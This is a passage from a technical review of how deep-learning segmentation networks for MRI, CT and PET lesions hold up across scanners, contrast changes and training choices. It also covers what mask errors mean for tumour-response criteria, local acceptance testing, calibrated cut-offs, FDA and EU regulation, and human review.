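Tests at a new hospital come closest to ordinary use, but the scanner, patients and experts all change at once. Molchanova, Cagol and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation*, trained nnU-Net to find multiple sclerosis lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These lesions are small and faint. The study used 656 scans from four centres, three of which supplied training data. The table gives the results for patients with multiple sclerosis on MP2RAGE, one of the two MRI sequences tested.

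| Centre | Scanner | Test scans | Dice score | Lesion F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Siemens, 3 tesla | 50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Lausanne | Siemens, 3 tesla | 14 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| US National Institutes of Health | Siemens, 7 tesla | 6 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Louvain (not used in training) | GE, 3 tesla | 72 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The overall lesion F1 score was 0.64 at the three training centres and 0.50 at the new one. The new centre's score would be lower without the 40 people who had other conditions that resemble multiple sclerosis. The correct output for them was an empty mask, and their average was 0.63. But the new centre did not do much worse than Lausanne, which had supplied training scans, so a new scanner alone doesn't explain the differences between centres.

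The network scored lowest on scans from the 7-tesla machine, which had the strongest magnet. At 7 tesla, experts can see many lesions just under the brain's surface that are barely visible at 3 tesla, and these made up 59% of the lesions the network missed on the 7-tesla scans. The better images made the task harder by adding lesions that were rare in the training data, where only 31 of the 347 scans came from the 7-tesla machine.

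At Lausanne and Louvain, the researchers also compared two MRI sequences in the same patients. The average lesion F1 scores differed by about 0.01 at each centre. These averages could hide gains in some patients and losses in others, but they show no sign that switching sequences caused widespread failures.

Two experts then reviewed 109 of the network's false alarms at Louvain. They judged 95% and 88% of them, respectively, to be real multiple sclerosis lesions, and 27% and 50% to be lesions in the cortex that the original annotators had missed. They also thought that between 41% and 62% of the lesions they reviewed that the network had missed were not multiple sclerosis lesions. Each centre had used its own MRI sequences and labelling guidelines. Part of the fall in lesion F1 score from 0.74 in Basel to 0.44 in Louvain may therefore come from differences in what the original annotators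 marked, rather than from any effect of the scanner on the network.

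## Training and architecture changes as tests of the cause

Patient data rarely show whether a network misses faint lesions because its training was too narrow or because the scans lack the information needed to detect them. To help separate these causes, researchers retrain the same network on more varied lesions and check whether it finds lesions it previously missed in the same unaltered scans. They need to interpret any improvement carefully, because almost any extra variation can help a network that has few scans to learn from.

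### Varying tumour intensity in training

Rangnekar and colleagues, whose formula for altering tumour voxels appeared earlier, ran the most direct test. They took two networks, SMIT and Swin UNETR, that had already learned general features from thousands of CT scans, and trained them to outline rectal cancer on 169 MRI scans. Each network combines a transformer, which weighs information from across a block of the scan, with a U-Net decoder. They then tested both networks on 247 MRI scans from a separate clinical trial.

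During training, with a probability of 0.3, the software changed the intensities of a tumour but not of the surrounding tissue. It multiplied the tumour's intensities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 and then added a random shift between −0.2 and 0.2. A tumour voxel at 0.4 could end up anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Because these changes are large, the experiment tests whether training on a wider range of tumour intensities helps. It can't show whether a change as small as 2 HU does harm.

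The researchers made a second change, unrelated to tumour intensity. SMIT's input is a block 128 slices deep, but the median test scan had only 93, so software filled the rest with zeros. A transformer divides a fixed total weight among all parts of its input, and empty slices take some of that weight away from real tissue. Cutting the block to 64 slices removed the padding from most scans. The table shows the original version of each network, then the version with varied tumour intensities, then the version with the shallower block as well. Surface Dice uses a 2 mm tolerance.

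| Network | Training | Tumours found | Median surface Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIT | Original | 86.2% | 0.559 |
| SMIT | Varied intensities | 88.7% | 0.587 |
| SMIT | Varied intensities, shallower block | 91.1% | 0.624 |
| Swin UNETR | Original | 78.5% | 0.532 |
| Swin UNETR | Varied intensities | 87.0% | 0.589 |
| Swin UNETR | Varied intensities, shallower block | 88.7% | 0.621 |

Varying the intensities helped Swin UNETR most. It found 215 tumours instead of 194, and Rangnekar and colleagues report large gains in detection and surface Dice (p < 0.001). SMIT found 219 instead of 213, which could be chance (p > 0.05), but its surface Dice improved significantly (p = 0.003). The test scans were the same each time, so the original Swin UNETR missed at least some tumours that were visible enough to find. The original network was therefore fragile in the sense used earlier. However, a tumour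 counted as found at a Dice score of only 0.1, so some of the new masks may be poor.

The shallower block helped SMIT about as much as the varied intensities did. It raised detection by another 2.4 percentage points and surface Dice by 0.025 in a scan-by-scan comparison (p < 0.001). Crediting SMIT's full 4.9-point rise in detection to tumour intensity would therefore about double the apparent effect. Swin UNETR already needed less padding because it uses a block of 96 slices, and its scan-by-scan gain in surface Dice was only 0.005 and not significant (p = 0.118).

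It is unclear whether the variation had to be inside the tumour to help, because Rangnekar and colleagues did not train a version that rescaled the whole scan by the same amounts. Some of the gain may come from extra variation of any kind. Their edit also stopped abruptly at the edge of the expert's mask, which gave some training tumours an artificial outline that no test scan has. A tapered edit might have helped more.

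### Training on only bright or only dark tumours

Rangnekar and colleagues also did the reverse experiment by narrowing the training range. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the tumours into bright ones with sharp edges and dark ones with blurred edges, then trained SMIT on one type at a time. The reported percentages correspond to 114 bright and 133 dark tumours in the test set. The first row gives the final network from the table above, with both changes.

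| Tumours in training | Bright tumours found | Dark tumours found | Surface Dice, bright | Surface Dice, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 96.5% | 85.7% | 0.690 | 0.522 |
| Bright only | 96.5% | 58.6% | 0.680 | 0.506 |
| Dark only | 87.7% | 82.0% | 0.594 | 0.587 |

A network trained only on bright tumours missed 55 of the 133 dark ones, compared with 19 for a network trained on both types. Training on only one type meant fewer scans to learn from, but the network trained only on dark tumours lost much less performance on bright ones. As with the simulated breast masses, a cut-off set too high for faint lesions could explain this asymmetry. But a lower cut-off wouldn't explain why the network trained on dark tumours did worse on bright tumours than the one trained on bright tumours. The network trained on dark tumours may have learned an upper limit on how bright a tumour can be.

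This is the clearest evidence that training on a narrow range of lesions can cause missed lesions. It seems to conflict with the stroke CT study, where removing the faintest slices from training barely changed the scores. The results may differ because the stroke network was still trained on lesions of intermediate contrast, whereas the other network was trained on nothing like a dark tumour.

Brightness may matter more here than lesion contrast. Rangnekar and colleagues call the dark tumours low-contrast, but they measured contrast against all the other tissue in the scan, not just the tissue next to each tumour. By that measure, the tumours the final SMIT network missed differed more from the background than those it found (median contrast −0.364 versus −0.229). The missed tumours also had less distinct edges and were much smaller (median volume 3.4 ml versus 13.1 ml). Small size could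 explain many of the remaining misses.

### Synthetic images with random contrast

Another approach removes the link between a tissue and its usual brightness. It starts from a label map, which records the tissue type of every voxel but not its intensity. For each training image, software picks a random mean and standard deviation for each tissue, then fills the tissue's voxels with values drawn from a normal distribution with those parameters. It also adds defects such as uneven brightness and thick slices. White matter may be bright in one image and nearly black in the next, so the network has to rely on shape, position and differences between neighbouring regions. SynthSeg, which segments healthy brain structures, uses this method.

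Chalcroft, Pappas and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to strokes in *Synthetic Data for Robust Stroke Segmentation*. They pasted masks of real strokes onto tissue maps from 2,579 healthy brains, softened the edges and varied the lesion's strength from place to place to imitate penumbra. They trained one network on images generated from these maps and 419 real T1 scans, and a baseline on the real scans alone.

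On 131 new scans similar to the real training scans, the baseline had a mean Dice score of 0.575 and the network with synthetic training 0.482. Chalcroft and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant, but a loss of 0.09 would matter if it were real. Only 14% of the second network's training images were real, so it trained less on real scans than the baseline did, which may explain its lower score.

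Both networks were then tested on 28 patients from another dataset, each scanned with four MRI sequences. The baseline's median Dice score was 0.000 on every sequence. Synthetic training raised it to 0.212 on FLAIR, 0.111 on T2, 0.110 on T1 and 0.056 on diffusion MRI. The gains on FLAIR and T2 were significant, but masks this poor would be of little clinical use. Unfamiliar contrast was not the only problem, because the baseline was trained on T1 scans and still failed on them. The strokes were also more recent than those in the training set.

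Results for multiple sclerosis are much better. *TimeLesSeg* (Caselles-Ballester, Martínez-Heras and colleagues, 2026) trained a network entirely on synthetic images. It generated 16,875 training examples from label maps of only nine brains by varying the lesions and intensities. The network also takes a lesion mask from an earlier scan as a second input, which is left empty if there is none.

On FLAIR scans from four datasets, TimeLesSeg's median Dice score was between 0.61 and 0.66. It beat WMHSynthSeg, an older network trained in a similar way, by 0.27 to 0.32. It also scored higher than SAMSEG, which estimates each tissue's intensity separately for each scan, although two of the four differences were not significant.

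Any loss of accuracy on familiar contrasts is harder to measure. LST-AI is a conventional program trained on 491 pairs of real T1 and FLAIR scans, and it needs both sequences. The table compares its median Dice scores with TimeLesSeg's.

| Dataset | TimeLesSeg, FLAIR only | TimeLesSeg, T1 and FLAIR | LST-AI, T1 and FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital Clínic, Barcelona | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ISBI | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
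| MSLesSeg | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| OpenMS | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

With both sequences, TimeLesSeg trails by 0.06 to 0.24. But on three datasets it did better without the T1 scan, so much of the gap comes from how it combines sequences. It segments each sequence separately and averages the probabilities. A lesion voxel with a probability of 0.8 on FLAIR and 0.1 on T1 averages 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude it. If TimeLesSeg is given whichever input works better, the gap shrinks to between 0 and 0.14. The Barcelona comparison is also biased towards LST-AI, because experts made the reference masks by correcting LST-AI's output.

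The gap between LST-AI and TimeLesSeg nearly disappeared in a clinical trial with 258 patients scanned at several British centres. LST-AI's median Dice score was 0.58, and TimeLesSeg's was 0.56 using FLAIR alone. A version of nicMSlesions trained on 90 real FLAIR scans reached 0.48. This suggests that training with random contrast helps when scanners vary, although TimeLesSeg and nicMSlesions also differ in design.

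Neither stroke nor multiple sclerosis results show that such training protects a network when a lesion fades. Caselles-Ballester and colleagues kept a synthetic scan only if the lesions stood out clearly from white matter. They measured this as

separation = |mean of white matter − mean of lesion| / (standard deviation of white matter + standard deviation of lesion),

and required a value above the 80th percentile for all pairs of tissues in that scan. In their settings, two random tissues differ by 83 units on average and their standard deviations add up to about 30, which gives a separation of roughly 2.8. The toy stroke's separation is 3/(7 + 7) = 0.21, so almost any scan like it would fail the test.

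Without this filter, about 8% of synthetic scans would have mean lesion and white matter intensities within 10 units of each other on a scale of 250, and some of those lesions would be practically invisible. Training on them would reward guessing, as adversarial training does when the perturbations erase the lesion. But with the filter, a network described as contrast-agnostic learns to accept bright or dark lesions without necessarily learning to find faint ones.

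### Removing skip connections

Sensitivity to brightness might also come from the network's structure. The top skip connection in a U-Net copies features from the first encoder stage almost directly to the output, and these features are still close to the raw intensities. In *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) removed the skip connections step by step, starting from the top.

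The first experiments used 1,000 artificial microscope images, made by placing copies of three malaria cells on a plain background. Multiplying the brightness of the test images by factors between 0.5 and 1.75 lowered the networks' overlap scores by as much as almost 80%. Removing only the top connection improved scores on altered and unaltered images, but removing all the connections usually made the network worse than the original. Later experiments used two sets of tissue slides and one set of heart MRI scans. Without the top connection, scores rose by up to 10% on images from the scanner used in training and by up to 13% on images from other scanners.

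Wilm and colleagues suggest that the top connection reintroduces brightness information that the deeper layers had filtered out. To check this, they darkened the images by 25% and measured how much the output of each layer changed. As they expected, the change was largest in the first layers and shrank towards the deepest part of the network. It rose again slightly in the decoder, both in the original U-Net and in the version without the top connection, so the reintroduced brightness information can't be the whole explanation. The version without the connection also scored better on unaltered images, which suggests that removing it has a more general benefit.

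Wilm and colleagues' test exaggerates how much brightness would matter for many MRI networks. They deliberately trained without varying the colours or brightness, and they didn't normalise the microscope images. Many MRI networks use z-scored images, which cancels uniform brightness changes.

Skip connections may matter most for lesions that blend into their surroundings. In *Do we really need that skip-connection?*, Kamath, Willmann and colleagues (2023) made artificial images whose target and background textures ranged from clearly different to nearly alike. They compared a standard U-Net, one without skip connections, and one with attention gates, which learn how much of each connection's signal to let through. Skip connections made little difference when the textures were easy to tell apart, but became essential when the textures were similar.

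Kamath and colleagues found that networks with skip connections lost more accuracy than networks without them on breast ultrasound, colon tissue slides and heart MRI that differed from the training data. A 2025 extension of the work supports this less strongly. Networks without skip connections did best in 7 of 16 robustness tests, networks with enhanced skip connections in 6, and standard networks in 3. These results don't clearly favor removing the connections over improving them.

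The best choice of skip connections also depends on the data. In *Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections* (2023), a U-Net without any skip connections did worse than the standard U-Net on photographs of skin lesions, but about as well on colon tissue and abdominal organs. Keeping just one connection worked best for the abdominal organs. None of these experiments tested lesions on CT or MRI, so they provide little evidence on whether a stroke network with fewer connections would handle fading better.

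### Fine detail inside the network

Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, tested whether networks depend on fine detail by altering their internal results instead of the image. Each filter in a network outputs a grid of values, which can be written as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. Kashyap removed the finest waves from these grids throughout three trained networks, without retraining them, and for comparison filtered the polyp images themselves at the same nominal strength. The table shows the resulting change in Dice score on 62 images of bowel polyps and 260 of skin lesions.

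| Network | Polyps, filtered inside the network | Polyps, filtered image | Skin lesions, filtered inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with convolutions | −100% | −20.0% | −9.4% |
| VM-UNet | −73.2% | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Swin UNETR | −30.9% | −0.8% | −0.6% |

The large losses on polyps don't prove that the networks recognise polyps by texture. Sharp outlines also consist of fine waves, and filtering every stage gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. A network could fail this test and still handle real scans well. Filtering the images, which is closer to the effect of a blurry camera, did much less harm. Kashyap also trained each network only once, so some of the differences between networks may be due to chance.

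Kashyap retrained VM-UNet on images with altered spatial frequencies, which reduced the drop in its score on filtered images from 6.2% to 1.1%. But filtering inside the network still lowered its score by 73.2%. The training had made the network more robust to one change in the image without removing its internal dependence on fine detail. Similarly, a network trained on more varied tumour intensities may still rely on intensity but work over a wider range of values.

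### What a network may lose by ignoring intensity

Making a network less sensitive to lesion intensity can also make it mark more healthy tissue. Suppose a stroke's contrast falls from 3 to 2 HU, and the designer of the toy detector lowers its cut-off from 1.5 to 1 HU to compensate. The detector then finds 98% of the faded lesion instead of 84%. But the share of healthy brain it marks rises from 0.135% to 2.3%, and the marked healthy area is now more than twice the size of the lesion.

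| Brightening of the lesion (HU) | Dice score, cut-off 1.5 HU | Dice score, cut-off 1 HU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The new response curve is almost flat over the first 1 HU, yet the detector is much less accurate there. A flat curve alone therefore does not show that a remedy works. Averaging over more voxels would avoid some of this loss of accuracy, but only in large lesions.

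Marking both darker and brighter lesions reduces accuracy less. If the detector keeps its original cut-off but also marks tissue that is 1.5 HU brighter than normal, its false alarms double and its Dice score falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

Real networks show some signs of this trade-off. Using FLAIR alone, TimeLesSeg marked a larger share of healthy voxels as lesion than LST-AI did with both sequences, in all four datasets. In Barcelona, the median was 454 per million for TimeLesSeg and 145 for LST-AI. With both sequences, TimeLesSeg's figure fell to 130, but on most datasets it then overlapped less well with the experts' masks. The first comparison can't separate the effect of random contrast from that of the second sequence. Chalcroft and colleagues also suspect that false alarms, more than missed lesions, explain their networks' poor scores on unfamiliar scans.

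The results for the rectal cancer networks are more reassuring. With varied tumour intensities, the median ratio of the network's tumour volume to the expert's moved from 0.90 to 0.99 for Swin UNETR and from 1.02 to 1.00 for SMIT, so the masks did not generally become too large. However, every patient in the test set had a tumour, so the study can't show how often the networks would mark one in a healthy rectum.

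Intensity can also carry information that a doctor needs. In the stroke measurements described earlier, penumbra averaged 34.7 HU and core 29.6 HU. If training shifted both at random by up to 5 HU without changing their labels, some penumbra would look like core, and the network would learn to give less weight to the difference. That would do little harm if the network only had to outline the whole stroke, but it could do serious harm if doctors used the mask to judge how much tissue treatment might still save.

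## What the evidence means for clinical use

A mask error matters to a patient when it changes a decision. The risk is greatest when doctors compare scans taken at different times. If a network marks a smaller share of a stable tumour on the later scan, the tumour seems to have shrunk.

### From a mask error to a treatment decision

Suppose a brain tumour stays at 10 ml. A network marks 95% of it in a scan from one scanner and 65% in a scan from another, and marks nothing outside it. The measured volumes are 9.5 ml and 6.5 ml. If the patient is scanned on the first scanner and then the second, the tumour seems to shrink by 3/9.5, or 32%. In the reverse order, it seems to grow by 3/6.5, or 46%.

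Trials of glioma treatments use standard criteria to judge such changes. *RANO 2.0* (Wen, van den Bent and colleagues, 2023) defines progression as a rise of at least 40% over the smallest volume measured at baseline or since treatment began, and a partial response as a fall of at least 65% from baseline. A review of the criteria, also titled *RANO 2.0* (Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues, 2025), lists a fall of 40% to 65% as a minor response. The table applies these limits to a tumour that never changes.

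| Share captured, first scan | Share captured, second scan | Apparent change | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | −32% | Stable disease |
| 95% | 55% | −42% | Minor response |
| 95% | 30% | −68% | Partial response |
| 80% | 95% | +19% | Stable disease |
| 65% | 95% | +46% | Progression |

The apparent shrinkage of 32% would therefore have no consequence at first, while the same error in reverse could lead clinicians to stop a treatment that was working. But if the patient returns to the first scanner for a third scan, the measured volumes are 9.5, 6.5 and 9.5 ml. The third scan then counts as progression even though it matches the baseline, because the 6.5 ml reading has become the reference.

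Real growth can also go unnoticed. If a patient moves from the first scanner to the second, the measured volume has to reach 13.3 ml (1.4 × 9.5) to count as progression. The network captures only 65% of the tumour on the second scanner, so the true volume would by then be 20.5 ml, more than double the original.

A clinician would probably notice the error if the software displayed the mask over the scan and a whole lobe of the tumour lay outside it. A loss spread evenly around the edge is harder to see, because for a spherical tumour, masks of 9.5 and 6.5 ml differ in radius by only 1.6 mm. If the report gives only a volume, the clinician has no mask to check, and a 46% increase from 6.5 to 9.5 ml might not raise suspicion. Sakata and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent glioblastomas grow by an average of 15% in 20 days, and at that rate a tumour would grow by 46% in under two months.

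RANO 2.0 offers some protection because it still recommends area, the product of a tumour's two perpendicular diameters, as the main measurement, with volume as an option. A doctor who measures the diameters directly on the scan avoids the mask error. Diameters taken from the masks would not help, because a uniform loss around the edge would make the area seem to grow by 29%, which is above the 25% threshold for progression.

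During the first 12 weeks after radiotherapy for glioblastoma, treatment effects often resemble growth, so a clinically stable patient stays in the trial until a repeat scan shows a further increase. A repeat on the same scanner would again give 9.5 ml, which is no further increase, and so reveal the false progression. After those 12 weeks, the criteria generally don't require a repeat scan.

Wen and colleagues also advise using the same scanner throughout, or at least the same magnet strength. Matching magnet strength alone may not be enough, because scan settings may have mattered more in van Nederpelt and colleagues' multiple sclerosis study.

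### Where Dice scores and clinicians disagree

In radiotherapy, the mask helps determine where the radiation goes, so any tumour it leaves out may receive too low a dose. In *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such masks and their usefulness to clinicians. They trained a 3D U-Net on PET/CT scans of 474 patients with head and neck cancer and tested it on 50 others. PET shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar, as many tumours do, and CT shows the anatomy. The network outlined the primary tumour and the lymph nodes the cancer had spread to.

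The researchers made 36 altered versions of each patient's scans by applying six defects at three strengths to either the PET or the CT images. On unaltered scans, the median Dice score was 0.766 for primary tumours and 0.698 for nodes. Blur, ghosting and motion typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Spike noise, which adds stripes to an image, and uneven brightness degraded the masks most, especially those for nodes, and sometimes erased a structure completely.

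Two radiation oncologists then rated a selection of masks from 1 (unusable) to 5 (fully acceptable). A rating of 3 or more counted as usable, so a usable mask may still need some corrections.

| Structure | Usable ratings, unaltered scans | Usable ratings, altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Primary tumour | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Lymph nodes | 73.4% | 27.9% |

(The abstract gives 50 unaltered cases, but the methods section gives 32. The percentages fit 32, since 51 and 47 of 64 ratings are 79.7% and 73.4%.)

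The fall for lymph nodes is a worst case. It comes from only 18 altered scans, all with the three defects that Schanne and colleagues judged most harmful. Spike noise and smoothly uneven brightness are also typical of MRI, so it is unclear how often hospital PET or CT scans would show similar defects.

Dice scores and ratings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for primary tumours and 0.5 for nodes. Some masks had an adequate Dice score but were clinically unacceptable, for example because they crossed the boundary of a critical structure. Low scores could also be misleading, since nearly three-quarters of the ratings for nodes were usable even though half of the node masks scored 0.698 or less. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* gives 0.75 to 0.86 as the score necessary for planning radiotherapy.

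A small median loss can also hide a dangerous error. Motion barely changed the median Dice score, but severe motion in the PET images created bright spots that looked like diseased nodes. A doctor who accepted one of these as a node might irradiate healthy tissue.

Ratings are also limited, because they depend on the rater. On unaltered scans, the two oncologists' agreement was 0.66 for primary tumours and 0.64 for nodes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them consistently judged the node masks more strictly. Both worked at the same hospital, so oncologists from different hospitals might disagree more.

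The study gives little evidence about lesion contrast, and none of its 36 alterations was confined to the lesion. Stronger contrast on PET was associated with slightly smaller losses from blur and motion, but the association was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Larger lesions lost more of their Dice score under noise, the opposite of what the toy detector predicts. One possible reason is that the network already segmented many small lesions poorly, so their scores could not fall as far.

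### Testing a network before local use

A hospital usually can't inspect a commercial network's training data, but it can test the network on its own scans. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong et al., 2024) presents a method that needs only the network's output and a small set of local CT scans with expert annotations.

Their software converts each scan from Hounsfield units to X-ray attenuation and removes the existing noise. It then simulates the X-ray measurements and reconstructs a new scan from them. Along the way it can add noise equivalent to a lower X-ray dose, a steel implant or a movement of the patient. The researchers adjust the simulation until the grain of its noise matches that of the local scans. They summarise the effect of noise as

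degradation = Σ w_s × (D_0 − D_s) / Σ w_s,

where D_0 is the mean Dice score on the original scans, D_s is the score at noise level s, and the weight w_s reflects how common that level is in the dataset. For their lung scans, the weights at 10, 20 and 50 HU of noise were 0.221, 0.044 and 0.006. The mildest level therefore determined 82% of the result.

Testing under noise can change which network looks best. On 30 liver scans, a 3D U-Net restricted to intensities between −60 and 160 HU had a mean Dice score of 0.91, while the same design without the restriction scored 0.81. But under noise the restricted network lost 0.22 and the unrestricted one lost 0.12, and subtracting these losses leaves both at about 0.69. nnU-Net started at 0.96 and lost only 0.06. These networks outlined the whole liver, which is much easier to find than a faint lesion.

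For lesions, the method needs two additions. First, the hospital should also report failures at each noise level, because weighting by frequency suits an estimate of average performance but almost ignores a rare level at which the network fails completely. Second, the method needs a test of lesion contrast, because all the current alterations affect the whole image. The software could change the lesion's attenuation before it simulates the X-rays. A 2 HU edit would change the attenuation by 0.2% of the value for water.

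A local acceptance test could start with consecutive patients from every scanner and protocol in use, including some without lesions so that the hospital can count false alarms. Experts would outline the lesions without seeing the network's masks. The hospital would then run the network on the original scans, on copies with whole-image changes such as added noise, and on copies in which only the lesion's intensity is changed, in small steps. The largest lesion change should reflect differences that occur locally. For example, in Okimoto and colleagues' study, two reconstructions of the same raw data differed by 3.6 HU in infarct contrast, so a hospital with similar software should test a change of at least that size.

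The hospital should set the pass limit before seeing any results. It might require that, when lesion contrast falls by the largest difference between local scanners, the network still find at least 95% of the lesions it found on the original scans. Listing each lesion's result with its size and contrast would show whether the missed lesions are mostly small or faint.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives similar advice in its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends setting success criteria in advance and generally testing on scans from different hospitals than the development scans.

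A test with no failures in 60 independent cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 7.7%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the hospital would need 299 cases without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If the 60 patients come equally from three scanners, each scanner has 20, and zero failures in 20 patients is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% on that scanner. Sixty lesions from six patients aren't 60 independent cases, because lesions in one patient share the same scan settings and often look alike.

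Leaving rejected scans out of the results can make a network look more reliable than it is. Some products reject images they classify as poor quality, and the FDA warns that these may instead be difficult cases. Suppose a program rejects 6 of 60 scans and succeeds on the other 54. The upper bound on the failure rate for processed scans is 5.4%, but if the program would have failed on all six rejected scans, its failure rate in the full group would be 10%. The hospital should report both figures.

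Hospitals need to repeat the test after a change in the network, the scanner, the reconstruction software, the X-ray dose or the timing of contrast injection. A new mix of patients may also justify repeating it. Hospitals particularly need to know about software updates, because manufacturers can agree some of them with the regulator in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these agreements for AI devices. A hospital can rerun the old test scans after an update to see whether the masks have changed, but it needs new scans after a scanner change.

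Between tests, staff can track the share of scans with no lesion marked, the average lesion volume and how often doctors correct a mask. A jump in any of these soon after a protocol change would be a reason to retest. These figures are imperfect warnings because the mix of patients may have changed at the same time.

### Uncertainty scores and calibrated cut-offs

Uncertainty scores could help identify doubtful masks. The simplest scores are based on the network's own probabilities. If many voxels have probabilities close to the cut-off, a small change in the scan could alter the mask, so the software can flag the case for review.

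However, this works poorly for a lesion that the network misses entirely. If every lesion voxel has a probability of 0.02, the output appears to be a confident prediction of healthy tissue. Highton and colleagues cite evidence that confidence scores have limited accuracy for recognising unfamiliar photographs and do significantly worse in medical segmentation. A commercial product may also show only the finished mask, without the probabilities.

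Conformal prediction uses scans with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of lesion voxels that a network misses. For each calibration scan, the method finds the highest probability cut-off that keeps this share within a chosen tolerance, such as 20%. It then picks a single cut-off low enough to meet that tolerance for most patients.

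With 49 calibration scans and a target of 80% of patients, the method ranks the 49 cut-offs from highest to lowest and uses the 40th. If a new patient comes from the same population, the highest cut-off that works for that patient is equally likely to fall in any of 50 places in the ranking. In 40 of those places, it is at least as high as the chosen cut-off, which will then also work for the patient. The chance of meeting the tolerance is therefore at least 40/50, or 80%.

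Tan and colleagues tested this with five networks on six sets of scans. On one set of kidney scans, nnU-Net missed an average of 51% of lesion voxels with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Calibrating the cut-off so that the network would miss at most 20% of lesion voxels in 80% of patients reduced the average to 9%. Across all networks and datasets, 30% to 63% of scans were within the 20% tolerance at the usual cut-off, compared with 79% to 83% after calibration.

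A lower cut-off finds more of the lesion partly because it marks more tissue. Marking the entire scan would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. Tan and colleagues also report how much of the image each network marks, but this doesn't show how much of the marked tissue is healthy, so a hospital would need to measure false alarms as well.

The guarantee also applies to the share of lesion voxels missed rather than the number of lesions missed. In the earlier five-lesion example, a network that misses all four small lesions misses only 4% of the lesion voxels, so it would meet even a 5% tolerance.

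Changing scanners can break the guarantee because new scans no longer resemble the calibration set. Suppose lesion contrasts on scanner A are spread evenly between 2 and 7 HU. The toy detector finds at least 90% of a lesion if its contrast exceeds the cut-off by at least 0.64 HU. With a cut-off of 1.86 HU, it meets this target for lesions with a contrast of at least 2.5 HU, which 90% of patients have. If every lesion has 1 HU less contrast on scanner B, only 70% of patients reach 2.5 HU. The failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, even though the network and the cut-off are the same.

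Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when the calibration and test scans differ in this way. They did not test this in their experiments, because they split each dataset at random, which mixed its scanners across the two halves. They suggest giving more weight to calibration scans that resemble the new ones, but did not try it.

Calibrating separately for each scanner is simpler. A guarantee for 95% of patients requires at least 19 calibration scans. With exactly 19, the method must use the lowest of the 19 cut-offs, which may mark a lot of healthy tissue as lesion. Van Nederpelt and colleagues' results for LST suggest that the effort can be worthwhile, as long as the lesions remain visible.

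### What regulators require

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends tests similar to several of these. Manufacturers should assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk justifies it. The guidance also recommends that they describe the scanners, imaging protocols and reconstruction methods used to produce their data, and report performance separately by type of equipment. FDA suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US hospitals or health systems may be appropriate.

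These recommendations are not legally binding. FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version as lower priority, to be published only as resources permit, and that fiscal year ended in September. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers monitoring after sale, but for generative AI rather than ordinary segmentation networks.

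Monitoring requirements depend on how a product reaches the US market. The most common route for AI devices is a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for these submissions. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for devices that go through its strictest review. Under separate rules, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A network that gradually marks less of each tumour might never trigger such a report, because someone first has to notice the change.

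In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use, and manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds requirements on robustness, suitable training and test data, and human oversight. These systems include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, but the requirements won't apply to medical devices before August 2027.

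Neither the EU laws nor the FDA's recommendations on robustness specifically call for a test that changes only the lesion. A manufacturer could include one to cover a foreseeable change in input data, but could also meet the general wording by testing with whole-image noise and reporting results from several scanners. Those tests can miss a weakness to lesion-only changes. Hospitals that want a lesion-only test will probably have to ask for it or run it themselves.

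### Human review

Reviewing every mask is a sensible safeguard and should work best for obvious errors. In the head and neck study, the two oncologists agreed more closely about masks from altered scans (0.83) than about masks from unaltered ones, perhaps because badly damaged masks were easy to recognise. This measure of agreement also tends to be higher when mask quality varies more, which may explain part of the increase.

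Human review may be less effective for faint lesions because the reviewer may miss the same ones as the network. If a network misses 10% of lesions and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 2% of all lesions go unnoticed. But in Schön and colleagues' study, neuroradiologists missed 23 of 34 small infarcts on CT. If a reviewer missed the same proportion of the lesions that the network missed, 6.8% of all lesions would go unnoticed.

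People and networks do not always miss the same lesions, though. In Molchanova and colleagues' study, experts judged some of the network's false alarms to be real lesions that the original annotators had missed, so the network's mask can help a reviewer find disease. To benefit from both an independent reading and the mask, the reviewer could read the scan before looking at the mask. This takes longer than approving a finished mask, so the network would save less time.

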